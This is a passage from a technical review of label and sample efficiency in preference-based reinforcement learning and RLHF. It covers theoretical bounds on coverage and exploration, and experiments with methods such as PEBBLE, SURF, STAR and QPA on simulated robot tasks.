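| Chance of a good response at the start | $R_{\max}/\beta$ | Exponential cap | Coverage coefficient | Success rate of the best penalized policy |
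|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,050 | 10 | 22,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 10 | 22,000 | 21,600 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 14 | 1.2 million | 560,000 | 53% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 485 million | 1.05 million | 99.8% |

The cap doesn't make the problem easier. In the second row, the penalty for deviating from the starting policy is so heavy that even the best policy produces the correct sequence only 2% of the time, so training can improve very little. Once the penalty is light enough to allow reliable success, the coefficient is again about a million.

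### Active exploration removes coverage from the label count

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves the lower bound for passive exploration with an example that has only two possible answers. If the starting policy gives the better answer a tiny probability, Online DPO may never sample it. With $\beta=0.01$, the method can run for about 134,000 rounds and still fall short of the best penalized reward by at least 1/8. The probability of this failure doesn't shrink as $\beta$ does. A method that deliberately tried both answers would find the better one almost immediately.

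Their alternative, XPO, explores actively. Each round, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the starting policy, and the judge compares them. It then trains on the usual DPO loss plus a term that lowers the probability of responses drawn from the starting policy. This leaves more probability for responses the learner hasn't seen, which XPO treats optimistically. The policy earns a high reward if the optimism is justified, and otherwise the feedback corrects the error.

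For policies built on $d$ features, XPO needs feedback of the order

$$\frac{d^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalized reward. The coverage coefficient has disappeared. With $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000, whether the starting policy finds a good response once in a thousand tries or once in a million. For the thousand-to-one case this is no better than the 1,000 in the passive lower bound, but the two figures omit different constants, so they can't settle which method would win. They do show that poor coverage need not raise the amount of feedback without limit.

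Foster and colleagues state this bound for numerical scores, such as those from a program that checks proofs, and leave out a factor that grows polynomially with $R_{\max}$. Comparisons add a further factor that grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$.

### Computation still pays for poor coverage

XPO's guarantee assumes that the learner can find the policy that minimizes its training objective, which the exploration term makes hard. Foster and colleagues therefore count how many responses an algorithm must generate, whether or not anyone scores them. They prove that, for some tasks, an algorithm that learns about responses only by sampling them must generate on the order of $\min\{C_{\text{cov}},\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)\}$ responses, up to constants, including in the exponent. This bound does not cover algorithms that request feedback on at least an eighth of all possible responses, or tasks with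 few features.

In the proof, one good response is hidden among many useless ones. The algorithm can search for it by adjusting the model's parameters blindly, which takes a number of tries exponential in the number of features, or it can keep sampling from the starting model until the good response appears. With active exploration, people don't have to judge the failed responses, but the model still has to generate them.

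SpannerSampling, the algorithm Foster and colleagues propose, comes close to this limit while keeping feedback low:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the starting model and compares their features.
2. It requests feedback only if a pair differs in a direction that earlier pairs have left uncertain. With $d$ features, such directions soon run out, so the number of requests stays bounded however many pairs it draws.
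3. It fits a reward model, then draws further responses from the starting model and keeps those with high predicted reward. It ignores predictions in directions that remain uncertain.
4. It gets feedback on the responses it kept, refits the reward model and repeats the last two steps.

The amount of feedback the algorithm needs does not depend on the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$, but the number of responses it generates is proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}$. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=10$, the feedback formula gives 10,000, before constants and logarithms. With $C_{\text{cov}}=1{,}000$, the formula for generated responses gives ten trillion, which should not be taken as a forecast. Even after training, each answer from the final policy can take on the order of $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws from the starting model.

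A good starting policy is therefore not strictly necessary for learning from few labels. Without one, REGIME needs more unlabeled interaction and SpannerSampling needs more generated responses. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the price of computing and on whether the extra steps run in a simulator or on a physical robot. The claim that a random start wastes labels is strongest for agents that explore passively, and part of that waste comes from how they explore.

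Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture about computational hardness, that no method can keep both feedback and computation low if it explores only by sampling from policies of the trained form, whatever its training objective and even when coverage is good. XPO explores this way. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling, because it filters the starting model's responses and so samples from a distribution outside that form.

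The 20-step lock opened after 20 failures rather than a million because it revealed progress at every step. This is consistent with the computational lower bound, which treats a whole response as a single action. Foster and colleagues also analyze exploration one step at a time, using a coefficient that measures coverage at each step. For 20 uniform binary choices, this per-step coefficient is at most 2, while the coefficient for whole sequences can be about a million. The feedback their step-by-step algorithm needs grows polynomially with the number of features and steps, and doesn't depend on coverage. The amount of sampling does depend on coverage, and grows polynomially with the per-step coefficient. The algorithm needs features from which the best choice at each step can be computed, so the features must show which unfinished responses are promising.

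### Comparing against an opponent that always loses

The exponential factor for comparisons and REGIME's $\kappa$ both arise because the answers to lopsided comparisons are nearly certain. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a practical weakness of methods such as XPO, which keep comparing new responses with ones from the starting policy.

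Suppose the current policy's response has a reward of 10, the best response has 12, and an opponent response from the starting policy has 0. The first two both beat the opponent almost every time, and their win rates differ by only about 4 in 100,000. Against an opponent with a reward of 10, the current response wins half the time and the best one wins 88% of the time, so the remaining room for improvement is much easier to see.

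Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent at intervals with the latest trained policy. Their proof uses the fact that if a response beats its opponent by at most 1 in reward, its reward shortfall from the best response is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate. With this change, the number of labels needed grows polynomially with the range of rewards. Xie and colleagues had described the exponential growth as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

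Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that existing optimistic methods can keep choosing uninformative comparisons, so that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for an exponentially long time. Their method instead directs queries at the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. Their proof for this method assumes a simplified setting with a fixed list of options.

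Zhan and colleagues propose an alternative in which the judge compares two actions in the same state instead of two whole runs. One action rarely makes as much difference as a complete run, so the comparison is less lopsided. But the judge must assess how well each action would turn out if the agent acted optimally afterwards. A chess master might be able to do this for two moves, but it might be much harder for a contractor comparing two torques on a robot's knee.

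A good starting policy helps the learner find strong responses. But these results suggest that it does not always make comparisons informative, because a fixed opponent becomes less useful as the learner improves.

### Features, judges and constants

Most of the label counts assume that the reward is a linear function of known features. If the features for the coffee-carrying arm omit whether the cup is upright, no number of labels will teach the arm to keep it upright. Neural networks, by contrast, learn their own features as they train. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to kernel models, which can represent nonlinear rewards and are mathematically related to very wide neural networks. It does not prove the same results for the networks people use. The results for language models require realizability, the assumption that the set of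 policies under consideration contains the best one.

The theorems also assume idealized judges, who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the same sensitivity for every pair, and notice everything that affects the reward. They therefore don't show whether flailing robots confuse people. REGIME might make any such confusion worse, because it selects pairs whose features differ as much as possible, and such behavior may look bizarre to the judge.

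The short formulas also omit constants and problem sizes that can be much larger than the quantities they include. REGIME's full bound contains the fourth power of the number of steps in a run, which is about 390,000 for 25 steps. That is more than 500 times the 700 labels that were enough for each robot task in 2017. The bound has to cover the worst task in its class, and those robot tasks were evidently much easier.

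The coverage coefficient is also hard to measure because it is defined relative to the best policy, which training is supposed to find. It depends on the single worst-covered response, so one rare phrasing of a good answer can make it very large even if other phrasings are common. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a tournament procedure for choosing among checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. The procedure scores each checkpoint by its worst coverage of any other checkpoint and picks the one with the best score. It is meant to select for coverage of the training data distribution, which may differ from what a judge would prefer, so experiments that start reinforcement learning from earlier and later checkpoints are a more direct test.

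## Experiments on unsupervised pretraining and relabeling

REGIME explores the whole environment before collecting any preference labels. PEBBLE also explores first, but far less. For 10,000 steps, about ten episodes of a simulated robot task, its agent earns reward only for reaching unfamiliar states. PEBBLE then starts collecting comparisons, and it recomputes the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues brought these two techniques, unsupervised pretraining and relabeling, to preference-based learning in 2021, and many later methods start from their setup.

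### A reward for visiting unfamiliar states

The practice phase needs a measure of how varied the agent's behavior is. PEBBLE uses the entropy of the states it visits,

$$\mathcal{H}(s)=-\mathbb{E}[\log p(s)],$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of visits around state $s$. Entropy is high when visits spread over many states and low when they pile up in a few.

Nobody knows $p$ for a robot with dozens of joint angles and velocities, so the method estimates it from distances. Suppose the buffer holds $N$ states, and the $k$-th nearest one to $s$ lies at distance $d$. A ball of radius $d$ around $s$ then contains about $k$ of the $N$ states, so the density is roughly $k/N$ divided by the ball's volume. With $q$ coordinates, the volume grows as $d^q$, which gives

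$$-\log p(s)\approx q\log d+\text{constant}.$$

The constant and the factor $q$ don't affect which states score higher. Dropping them leaves the reward that the agent receives at each step of practice, where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest stored state to the current one:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert.$$

For example, a robot's state might be its position along a track, with $k=2$ and a buffer holding the positions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. The second-nearest neighbor of the state at 0.1 is 0.1 away, so the reward there is the log of that distance, or −2.3. For the state at 2.0, the distance is 1.8 and the reward is 0.59. If the robot later visits 1.9 and 2.1, the reward at 2.0 also drops to −2.3. The robot therefore has to keep moving to new areas to earn a high reward.

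Unsupervised pretraining uses no human data, but it still depends on how someone chose to represent the state. The distance between states weights all coordinates equally, so if a velocity ranges over ten units and a joint angle over one, the agent gets far more reward for an unusual velocity than for an unusual joint angle.

### Keeping old experience usable

PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Off-policy algorithms keep their experience in a replay buffer and train on each stored step many times, so they usually need fewer steps in the environment than on-policy algorithms. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO updates the policy on runs from the current policy, then discards them and collects new ones.

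However, every stored step includes a reward, which in preference-based learning comes from the reward model in use when the step was stored. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms because they work better with a changing reward.

Suppose a two-legged robot lunges forward during pretraining and starts to topple. The buffer stores the state, the action, the next state and the novelty reward, say 0.6. In the first batch of comparisons, most clips show robots on the ground. The reward model learns that moving forward is good and relabels the lunge with a reward of 0.4. In the second batch, some clips show upright steps, which the judge prefers. The refitted model then relabels the lunge with a reward of −0.1.

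SAC trains its estimate of an action's value toward the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, plus a bonus for varied actions that this example leaves out. With γ = 0.99 and a next state worth 10, the target is 10.5 with the novelty reward, 10.3 under the first reward model and 9.8 under the second. Without relabeling, the old lunge still trains the estimate toward 10.5 while new lunges train it toward 9.8, so the policy is still partly rewarded for toppling. An error of 0.7 at every step of a long run would add up to an error of about 70 in the discounted return.

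After each update of the reward model, PEBBLE replaces the old reward of every stored step with one computed by the new model. The lunge still shows correctly what happens when the robot throws itself forward, so only its reward needs correcting. Relabeling requires some computation, but no further labels or environment steps.

### What PEBBLE achieved

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a simulated teacher that always preferred the clip with more true reward. They ran each experiment ten times and included the 10,000 pretraining steps in every learning curve. In the locomotion tasks, a cheetah had to run, and a two-legged robot and a four-legged robot had to walk. PEBBLE used up to 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, depending on the run. The baseline was the 2017 method reimplemented with PPO, which used up to 1,400 or 2,100 labels.

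With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. The baseline didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more labels. The two methods differ in learning algorithm, pretraining and query rule, so this comparison can't show which of them mattered. A cleaner test added only the pretraining to the baseline, which improved performance on the two walking tasks.

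The ablation on Quadruped-walk, a four-legged walking task, adds PEBBLE's components one at a time, with 1,400 labels in each run. Relabeling improved performance significantly, and adding pretraining made learning faster and improved final performance. The agent also learned more from comparisons of longer clips than of single steps, as one would expect if small advantages need time to build up.

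The ablation holds the number of labels fixed and measures the return, so it doesn't show how many labels pretraining saves. That would require finding how many labels an agent without pretraining needs to do equally well.

On Quadruped-walk, the teacher answered 70 queries every 20,000 steps, so 1,400 labels took 20 sessions. Only the first session, with 5% of the labels, exclusively compared behavior from pretraining. Even if random behavior would have made those 70 labels worthless, pretraining would directly save only 70 labels. Any larger saving has to come later, because a better first reward model leads to a better policy, which produces better clips for the next session. The agent also keeps the policy and stored experience from pretraining, which can speed up learning even if the first labels are no more informative.

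Budgets for robot-arm tasks were much larger. In six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward and beat the baseline. Four of the tasks had maximum budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels, and the other two, Sweep Into and Drawer Open, had 25,000 or 50,000. Even with pretraining and relabeling, a person taking three to five seconds per answer would need 21 to 69 hours to teach either of those two.

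PEBBLE's results also vary between studies. *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2023) gave it 1,000 labels on Quadruped-walk, and it reached a return of about 400, compared with about 980 for SAC with the true reward. Either the last 400 labels or small differences in setup matter a great deal on this task.

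### Which cost each part saves

Pretraining is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by using extra environment steps. Running 10,000 more steps is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot rewarded for reaching unfamiliar states could fall often.

Relabeling mainly saves environment steps, because it lets an off-policy algorithm reuse all its past experience. It saves labels only indirectly. Feedback sessions come at fixed intervals, so an agent that learns more from each 20,000 steps shows the teacher better behavior at the next session. If the teacher waited until the agent had fully adapted to each new reward model, much of this benefit would disappear, because a slower on-policy learner could reach the same point by running the simulator for longer.

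A good starting policy, such as a pretrained language model, behaves sensibly from the first query, whereas relabeling helps an agent without one improve faster between queries. Both can lower the label count in an experiment that stops after a fixed number of steps, so a lower count doesn't show that relabeling made any label more informative.

### Training on clips nobody labeled

Even with 1,400 labels, a judge sees only a small fraction of the agent's experience. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, used some of the rest. Their method adds two techniques to PEBBLE:

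- **Pseudo-labels.** The reward model predicts the judge's answer for pairs that nobody has labeled. If it is more than 99% sure (99.9% on some tasks), SURF trains on the prediction as if the judge had given it.
- **Cropping.** SURF cuts a shorter stretch out of each clip in a labeled pair and keeps the original label. The two cropped clips have equal length but can start at different points.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, 99% confidence means that the predicted totals differ by at least 4.6. A pseudo-label repeats what the reward model already predicts, so it adds no new information about what the judge wants. Training on pseudo-labels makes the model more consistent across the agent's experience. This can help if the model is broadly right, but it reinforces the mistake if the model is confidently wrong.

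Cropping assumes that the better clip is better throughout. This is usually roughly true when two robots walk at different speeds. The assumption fails if one robot is ahead until it falls near the end, because a crop that leaves out the fall will have the wrong label.

With a few hundred labels on one manipulation task, SURF succeeded almost every time and PEBBLE about half the time, averaged over five runs. But Verma and colleagues note that SURF's published results show no gain over PEBBLE on the four-legged robot.

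Their own method uses unlabeled experience differently. One part assumes that the judge would like any behavior not yet shown, and pushes the predicted rewards for that behavior toward those of preferred clips and away from those of rejected ones. Another part trains the reward model to represent states as close together if the agent can move between them in a few steps. With 1,000 labels, the combination performed about as well as SAC with the true reward on Quadruped-walk. The optimistic assumption is strange for an agent that starts at random, because most of its early unlabeled behavior is flailing. The tests covered only two tasks, so it isn't clear how often the assumption would do harm.

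### Preventing overconfidence

With few labels, a reward model can also become too sure of itself. If the judge prefers the first clip, the usual loss keeps falling as the predicted gap between the clips grows, and no finite gap is large enough. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation*, addressed this problem with a method called SEER. It replaces a label of (1, 0) with (1 − λ, λ), a standard technique called label smoothing. The loss for that pair is then lowest at a gap of

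$$R_1-R_2=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1 and 4.6 for λ = 0.01. Smoothing thus works against pseudo-labels, which SURF uses only for gaps of at least 4.6 and which push those gaps wider.

SEER also limits the effect of overestimated values. Suppose the replay buffer contains two actions for some state, with estimated values of 3 and 4, and the value network assigns 9 to an action the agent has never tried there. Ordinary training uses the 9 and passes the error back to earlier states. SEER computes a second, conservative estimate that considers only actions in the buffer, so its highest value here is 4. It then penalizes the policy for straying far from the one derived from this estimate.

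With 100 labels from a simulated teacher, SEER reached 96% of the best performance on the cheetah task. A person taking three to five seconds per label could give 100 in five to eight minutes. A year later, *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues) compared a refined version of SEER with earlier methods on small label budgets. The table gives average scores as a percentage of SAC's score with the true reward. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the value estimates trained on it perform.

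| Method | Three locomotion tasks (100 to 1,000 labels) | Three manipulation tasks (100 to 4,000 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 70% | 36% |
| SURF | 55% | 31% |
| MRN | 78% | 61% |
| STAR | 88% | 100% |

SURF does worse than PEBBLE here, although it did better in the SURF paper. The two comparisons used different tasks and amounts of feedback, with only five runs per task, so neither gives a reliable ranking. STAR's ablation is more informative because it changes one part at a time. On the cheetah task, the return was 492 with neither smoothing nor the restraint on the policy, 580 with smoothing alone, 609 with the restraint alone and 714 with both. On Window Open, a manipulation task with 100 labels, success rose from 10% with neither technique to 65% with both.

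All versions used the same kind of unsupervised exploration and the same number of labels, so the gains came from better use of the labels. Some of the harm that seems to come from a poor start is therefore due to fitting a neural network to 100 examples. The best amount of smoothing was also higher for tasks with few labels than for tasks with many, as one would expect if overfitting was the problem.

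If 100 labels were enough for nearly the best performance on the cheetah task, starting without a behavioral prior can't have wasted more than 100 labels there. This limit applies to a teacher that makes no errors and an agent that has had unsupervised pretraining, but it is far below the 700 human labels used in 2017.

### Practicing distinct behaviors

A policy that visits many states doesn't necessarily produce clips that are easy to tell apart. One restless policy might wander through everything a robot can do, and two clips of its wandering could look much the same. In 2025, Mu, Luan and colleagues, in *S-EPOA*, therefore replaced state-entropy practice with skill discovery. The policy receives an extra input $z$, which selects a skill, and earns the reward

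$$r^{\text{int}}=\log q(s\mid z)-\log p(s),$$

where $q(s\mid z)$ estimates how common state $s$ is under skill $z$, and $p(s)$ is how common it is overall. A state that is ten times as common under one skill as overall earns 2.3 under that skill. A state that every skill visits equally often earns nothing. The agent is thus rewarded for making its skills different from each other, so one skill might roll over while another shuffles sideways.

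Mu and colleagues tested all four combinations of old and new pretraining with old and new query selection on a running version of the four-legged task. Their simulated teacher answered at random when the two runs it compared had similar returns. Skill pretraining improved performance significantly with either query selection method. With a perfect teacher, the full method also learned faster than its competitors.

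The saving in labels is harder to establish. With 500 labels, S-EPOA reached an average return of 444, about the same as SURF's 438 with 1,000. This suggests that S-EPOA needed half as many labels, but SURF's results had a standard deviation of about 100, and there were only five runs. S-EPOA also includes SURF's pseudo-labels and cropping. Without them, it performed about as poorly as PEBBLE, so skill pretraining alone was not enough to produce the advantage.

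Pretraining ends before the first label, and clips can become similar again as the agent learns. In PB², Driss and colleagues keep three agents different throughout training. One agent, the anchor, maximizes only the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus when a classifier can tell from a state which agent produced it, as long as their return is at least 90% of the anchor's. The classifier's log-probability for the correct agent is −1.10 in a state that all three agents are equally likely to visit, and −0.11 in a state where it assigns that agent a probability of 90%. With the weight used for locomotion tasks, the bonus is 0.25 higher in the second state. After each feedback session, the other two agents copy the anchor's networks and start to diverge again.

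PB² had the largest advantage when the teacher made mistakes. With a perfect teacher, it did about as well on locomotion as QPA, a single-agent method that queries the teacher about the current policy's behavior. With a teacher that answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other, PB² reached a return of about 750 on the two-legged walking task, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE, over ten runs.

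Two small navigation tasks used budgets of 4 to 20 labels. In one, PB² did best with 4 labels but had lost its lead by 10. In the other, it did worst with 8 labels. A population can't explore much when it has very little feedback to adapt to.

Given the locomotion result, PEBBLE's ablation may understate how much pretraining would help human judges, because its teacher never erred on similar clips. Lee and colleagues' trials with human judges did not include a comparison without pretraining. The teachers in the S-EPOA and PB² experiments, by contrast, made mistakes on exactly the kind of pair that these methods are designed to avoid, which favors S-EPOA and PB² over methods that don't address the problem.

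### Exploring toward what the judge might like

State-entropy pretraining was still in use in 2026. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns several objectives from several teachers, starts with the same log-distance reward, as does the test bed in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has no separate practice phase. Its agent learns to predict the effects of its actions, and it plans by simulating many possible action sequences. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward and the value of its final state, plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the environment and the value. The agent takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again. Once the labels run out, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

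Unlike PEBBLE, UBP2 adds its exploration bonus to an estimate of what the judge wants, so an unfamiliar sequence scores lower if it is clearly bad than if it is promising. Over ten Meta-World tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76% during a million steps of training. A version with neither the uncertainty bonuses nor UBP2's query rule averaged 63%, and one with only the bonuses averaged 69%, so exploration and query selection each accounted for about half of the gain. Because these averages cover all of training, they depend on how fast the agent learns as well as how good its final policy is.

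The hardest tasks remained hard. UBP2 averaged 36% on Sweep Into and 30% on Hammer. The version without its additions managed 1% and 15%.

Other recent methods avoid exploration by starting from existing data. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, learn from recorded behavior before using any labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a pretrained video model to infer missing labels. Both use knowledge that an agent starting from scratch doesn't have.

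### What the standard tasks leave out

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with dense rewards. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) explains that the reward in Meta-World guides the arm continuously as it interacts with objects. The simulated teacher bases its preferences on this reward, so when two attempts to open a drawer both fail, it can still prefer the one in which the gripper came closer to the handle.

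This is like the combination lock whose judge can see how far each attempt got, so random behavior already produces useful comparisons. Other versions of the tasks reward only success, like the ordinary lock. *V-Simba* (2026) replaced the dense reward with a task-completion signal in four Meta-World tasks, including Hammer and Sweep Into, but did so to test ordinary reinforcement learning. Repeating PEBBLE's ablation on these versions would show much more about whether pretraining can replace a behavioral prior.

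The states are also small. A Meta-World state is a list of 39 numbers, and the distance between two states reflects physical differences between them. A color image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 21,168 numbers, and a shadow moving across the table can change more of them than a drawer opening. Park and colleagues tested SURF on images of this size, but Bai and colleagues leave image inputs and physical robots to future work on STAR.

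Even if each of the 39 numbers in a state could take only two values, there would be about 550 billion combinations, and 10,000 practice steps could visit at most 10,000 of them. Brief practice can still help because physics rules out most of these combinations and neighboring states often have similar rewards. But the novelty reward does not favor the states that a person cares about.

In the example of the robot arm carrying coffee past a laptop, knocking the fork off the table, spinning the marker and pushing the apple into the bowl all produce unfamiliar states, so they earn as much reward as keeping the cup upright. If one practice clip in 100 showed the arm holding the cup, only about three of the 140 random pairs in a first session would include such a clip. The judge would therefore compare varied behavior, but almost none involving the coffee.

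More practice would help only if it reached the right part of the space. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from Meta-World. Its method explores without a task and later infers how to act for a given reward, but this inference failed on five tasks held out from training. The researchers then tested a new reaching task in all 50 environments, placing the targets only near positions the gripper had visited while exploring.

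## Experiments on choosing which behaviors to compare in simulated control

Unlike unsupervised pretraining, which changes what the agent does before anyone judges it, active query selection changes only which of the agent's clips the judge sees. Cutting 10,000 steps into 50-step clips gives 200 clips and 19,900 possible pairs, but the PEBBLE experiments on a four-legged robot used only 70 pairs per session. If most pairs provide almost no information, a rule that finds the informative ones could save many labels without any behavioral prior.

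### Rules for picking pairs

Most methods draw a batch of candidate pairs at random from stored behavior and keep the ones a rule ranks highest. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidates for every pair they showed. The B-Pref benchmark of Lee and colleagues compared the first four of these rules, and later work added the fifth:

- Uniform sampling shows pairs at random and needs no reward model.
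- Disagreement sampling trains several reward models, usually three, from different random starting weights. Each predicts the probability that the judge prefers the first clip, and the rule keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most.
- Entropy sampling keeps the pairs with a predicted probability closest to one half. These pairs lie near the decision boundary, where a small change in reward would reverse the predicted answer.
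- Coverage sampling ignores the reward. It joins the states of both clips into one long list of numbers and measures the distances between lists. It then picks pairs one at a time so that no candidate is left far from every chosen pair.
- Recency sampling draws pairs at random from the agent's last few runs. A variant favors clips whose actions the current policy would be likely to take.

B-Pref also included hybrids, which first kept the most uncertain pairs and then applied the coverage rule to those.

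Suppose a four-legged robot is learning to walk, and three reward models each predict the probability that the judge prefers the first clip in each of four candidate pairs.

| Pair | Behavior in the clips | Episodes ago | Three predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Distance from pairs already chosen | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two nearly identical shuffles | 40 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 0.0006 |
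| B | A roll and a hop | 90 | 0.95, 0.15, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| C | A steady walk and a fall | 20 | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.003 |
| D | A quick step and a slow step | 2 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

Entropy sampling, applied here to the average prediction, picks A. Disagreement sampling picks B, coverage sampling picks C and recency sampling picks D.

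The last column gives the result of Bıyık and colleagues' information formula, treating the three models as equally likely to be right. Entropy sampling picks the pair for which all three models give each answer a probability of one half. This pair is the least informative because neither answer would help determine which model is right. Disagreement sampling picks the most informative pair.

But the robot stopped rolling and hopping 90 episodes ago. The bits in the last column measure how much an answer reveals about the reward, whether or not the robot will ever use that information. Pair D provides about a thirtieth as much information as pair B, but it concerns a choice the robot makes at every step.

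### Random pairs are hard to beat

Christiano and colleagues compared their disagreement rule with choosing pairs at random, using 700 simulated labels on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game, and found the rule unreliable. They called it a crude approximation and wrote that a method would ideally rank queries by the expected value of the information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's decisions.

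PEBBLE's experiments had similar results. Both disagreement and entropy sampling outperformed random sampling on the four-legged robot, but not on the simpler cheetah and two-legged tasks.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested the four-legged robot again, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 labels and ten runs per rule. Disagreement and entropy sampling again performed best. Coverage sampling did no better than random pairs and took longer to compute. Like PEBBLE's novelty reward, it weights all coordinates equally, so it can favor pairs that differ in ways the teacher ignores. All of these agents had also explored unfamiliar states before their first label, which may have left the coverage rule little variety to add.

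### More ties and higher returns

In one B-Pref experiment, the simulated teacher called two clips equal when their total true rewards differed by less than 10% of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length. For example, if a policy earns 600 in a 1,000-step episode, it earns an average of 30 in a 50-step clip, so the teacher would call two such clips equal if their rewards differed by less than 3.

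With 2,000 labels on the four-legged robot, disagreement and entropy sampling led to more "equal" answers than the other sampling rules, but the agents trained with them achieved higher returns. This is some evidence against the view that a pair is wasted if the judge can't rank it.

A tie can change the reward model a lot if the model predicted a clear preference. Model 1 in the example gives the roll a 95% chance of beating the hop. If the teacher prefers the roll, the slope of that model's loss with respect to the predicted difference is only 0.05 in size, so the model barely changes. If the teacher answers "equal", the slope is 0.45, nine times as large. The same answer also corrects Model 2, which gives the roll a 15% chance, but in the opposite direction and with a slope of 0.35.

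A tie is also useful when the clips differ a lot on individual features, as in the earlier example of speed and height.

The B-Pref result also depends on the teacher reliably answering "equal" only when the difference is small. A judge who had to pick a side would answer such pairs almost at random, so each label would carry much less information. The result therefore doesn't justify comparisons of near-identical flailing, or comparisons in which people have to guess, but it does show that the share of clear winners is a poor measure of how good a set of queries is.

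Some of the association may also arise because faster learning leads to more ties. The threshold for a tie rises with the policy's average return, so the same difference between clips is more likely to count as a tie for an agent that learns faster.

### Asking early or late

Preference-based methods also need a schedule for requesting labels. Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of labels. The first kept all sessions the same size. The second doubled the size of the first session and requested fewer labels as training went on, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. The third halved the first session and requested more labels later.

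Neither alternative brought a large gain on most tasks, although postponing labels should have helped if early ones were nearly worthless. The experiment shows little about labels collected from an untrained network, however, because the agents had already practiced, the teacher made no errors and the tasks had dense rewards. The result is also consistent with the poor performance of agents that received all their labels at the start, since every B-Pref schedule continued to collect labels as the agent improved.

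### Questions about abandoned behavior

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that apparently informative queries help so little because they can be about old experience. An off-policy agent keeps its past runs, including rolls and falls it gave up long ago. A label on such a clip may improve the reward model for that old behavior without affecting what the agent does next. They called this query-policy misalignment.

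In their demonstration, an agent had to cross a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10). It could move at most 1 along each axis per step, so the best route takes nine steps. A simulated teacher compared pairs of five-step clips by their distance from the goal, judging one pair per session and eight pairs in all.

Hu and colleagues ran PEBBLE with uniform, disagreement and recency sampling, each of which drew its first pair at random. After that, uniform and disagreement sampling typically chose clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Recency sampling chose clips from the agent's latest runs, and the agent trained with it performed much better than the other two. Its learned reward also penalized detours more strictly than the true reward did.

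The full method, QPA, draws its queries at random from the last 10 episodes on most tasks, and from the last 30 or 60 on three manipulation tasks. In the same experiments, PEBBLE's query buffer held 100 episodes. On the two-legged walking task, feedback sessions came every 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes. PEBBLE's buffer therefore went back five sessions, while QPA's covered only the second half of the episodes since the previous session.

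The table shows average returns on that task over five runs. SAC with the true reward earned 949.

| Labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
| 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 |

QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150, but this can't all be due to the choice of queries. QPA also draws half of its training steps from recent runs and cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each labeled pair. SURF, which also crops clips but selects queries by disagreement, achieved much of the same improvement over PEBBLE.

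To isolate the effect of the selection rule, Hu and colleagues ran a separate test in which they changed only PEBBLE's source of queries, on two tasks with the two-legged robot and one with the cheetah. The current policy was then far more likely to have produced the queried clips, and returns rose considerably.

Taking 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the entire replay buffer, and the rest from recent runs, reduced performance on the locomotion tasks. Old clips sometimes show high-reward behavior, but random sampling selects those clips only by chance and leaves fewer labels for the current policy's behavior.

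### Recent behavior and the need to explore

A short proof in the same paper explains why recent behavior might deserve the labels. Suppose the reward model's average error is ε over the states and actions the current policy visits. The resulting error in that policy's estimated value is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

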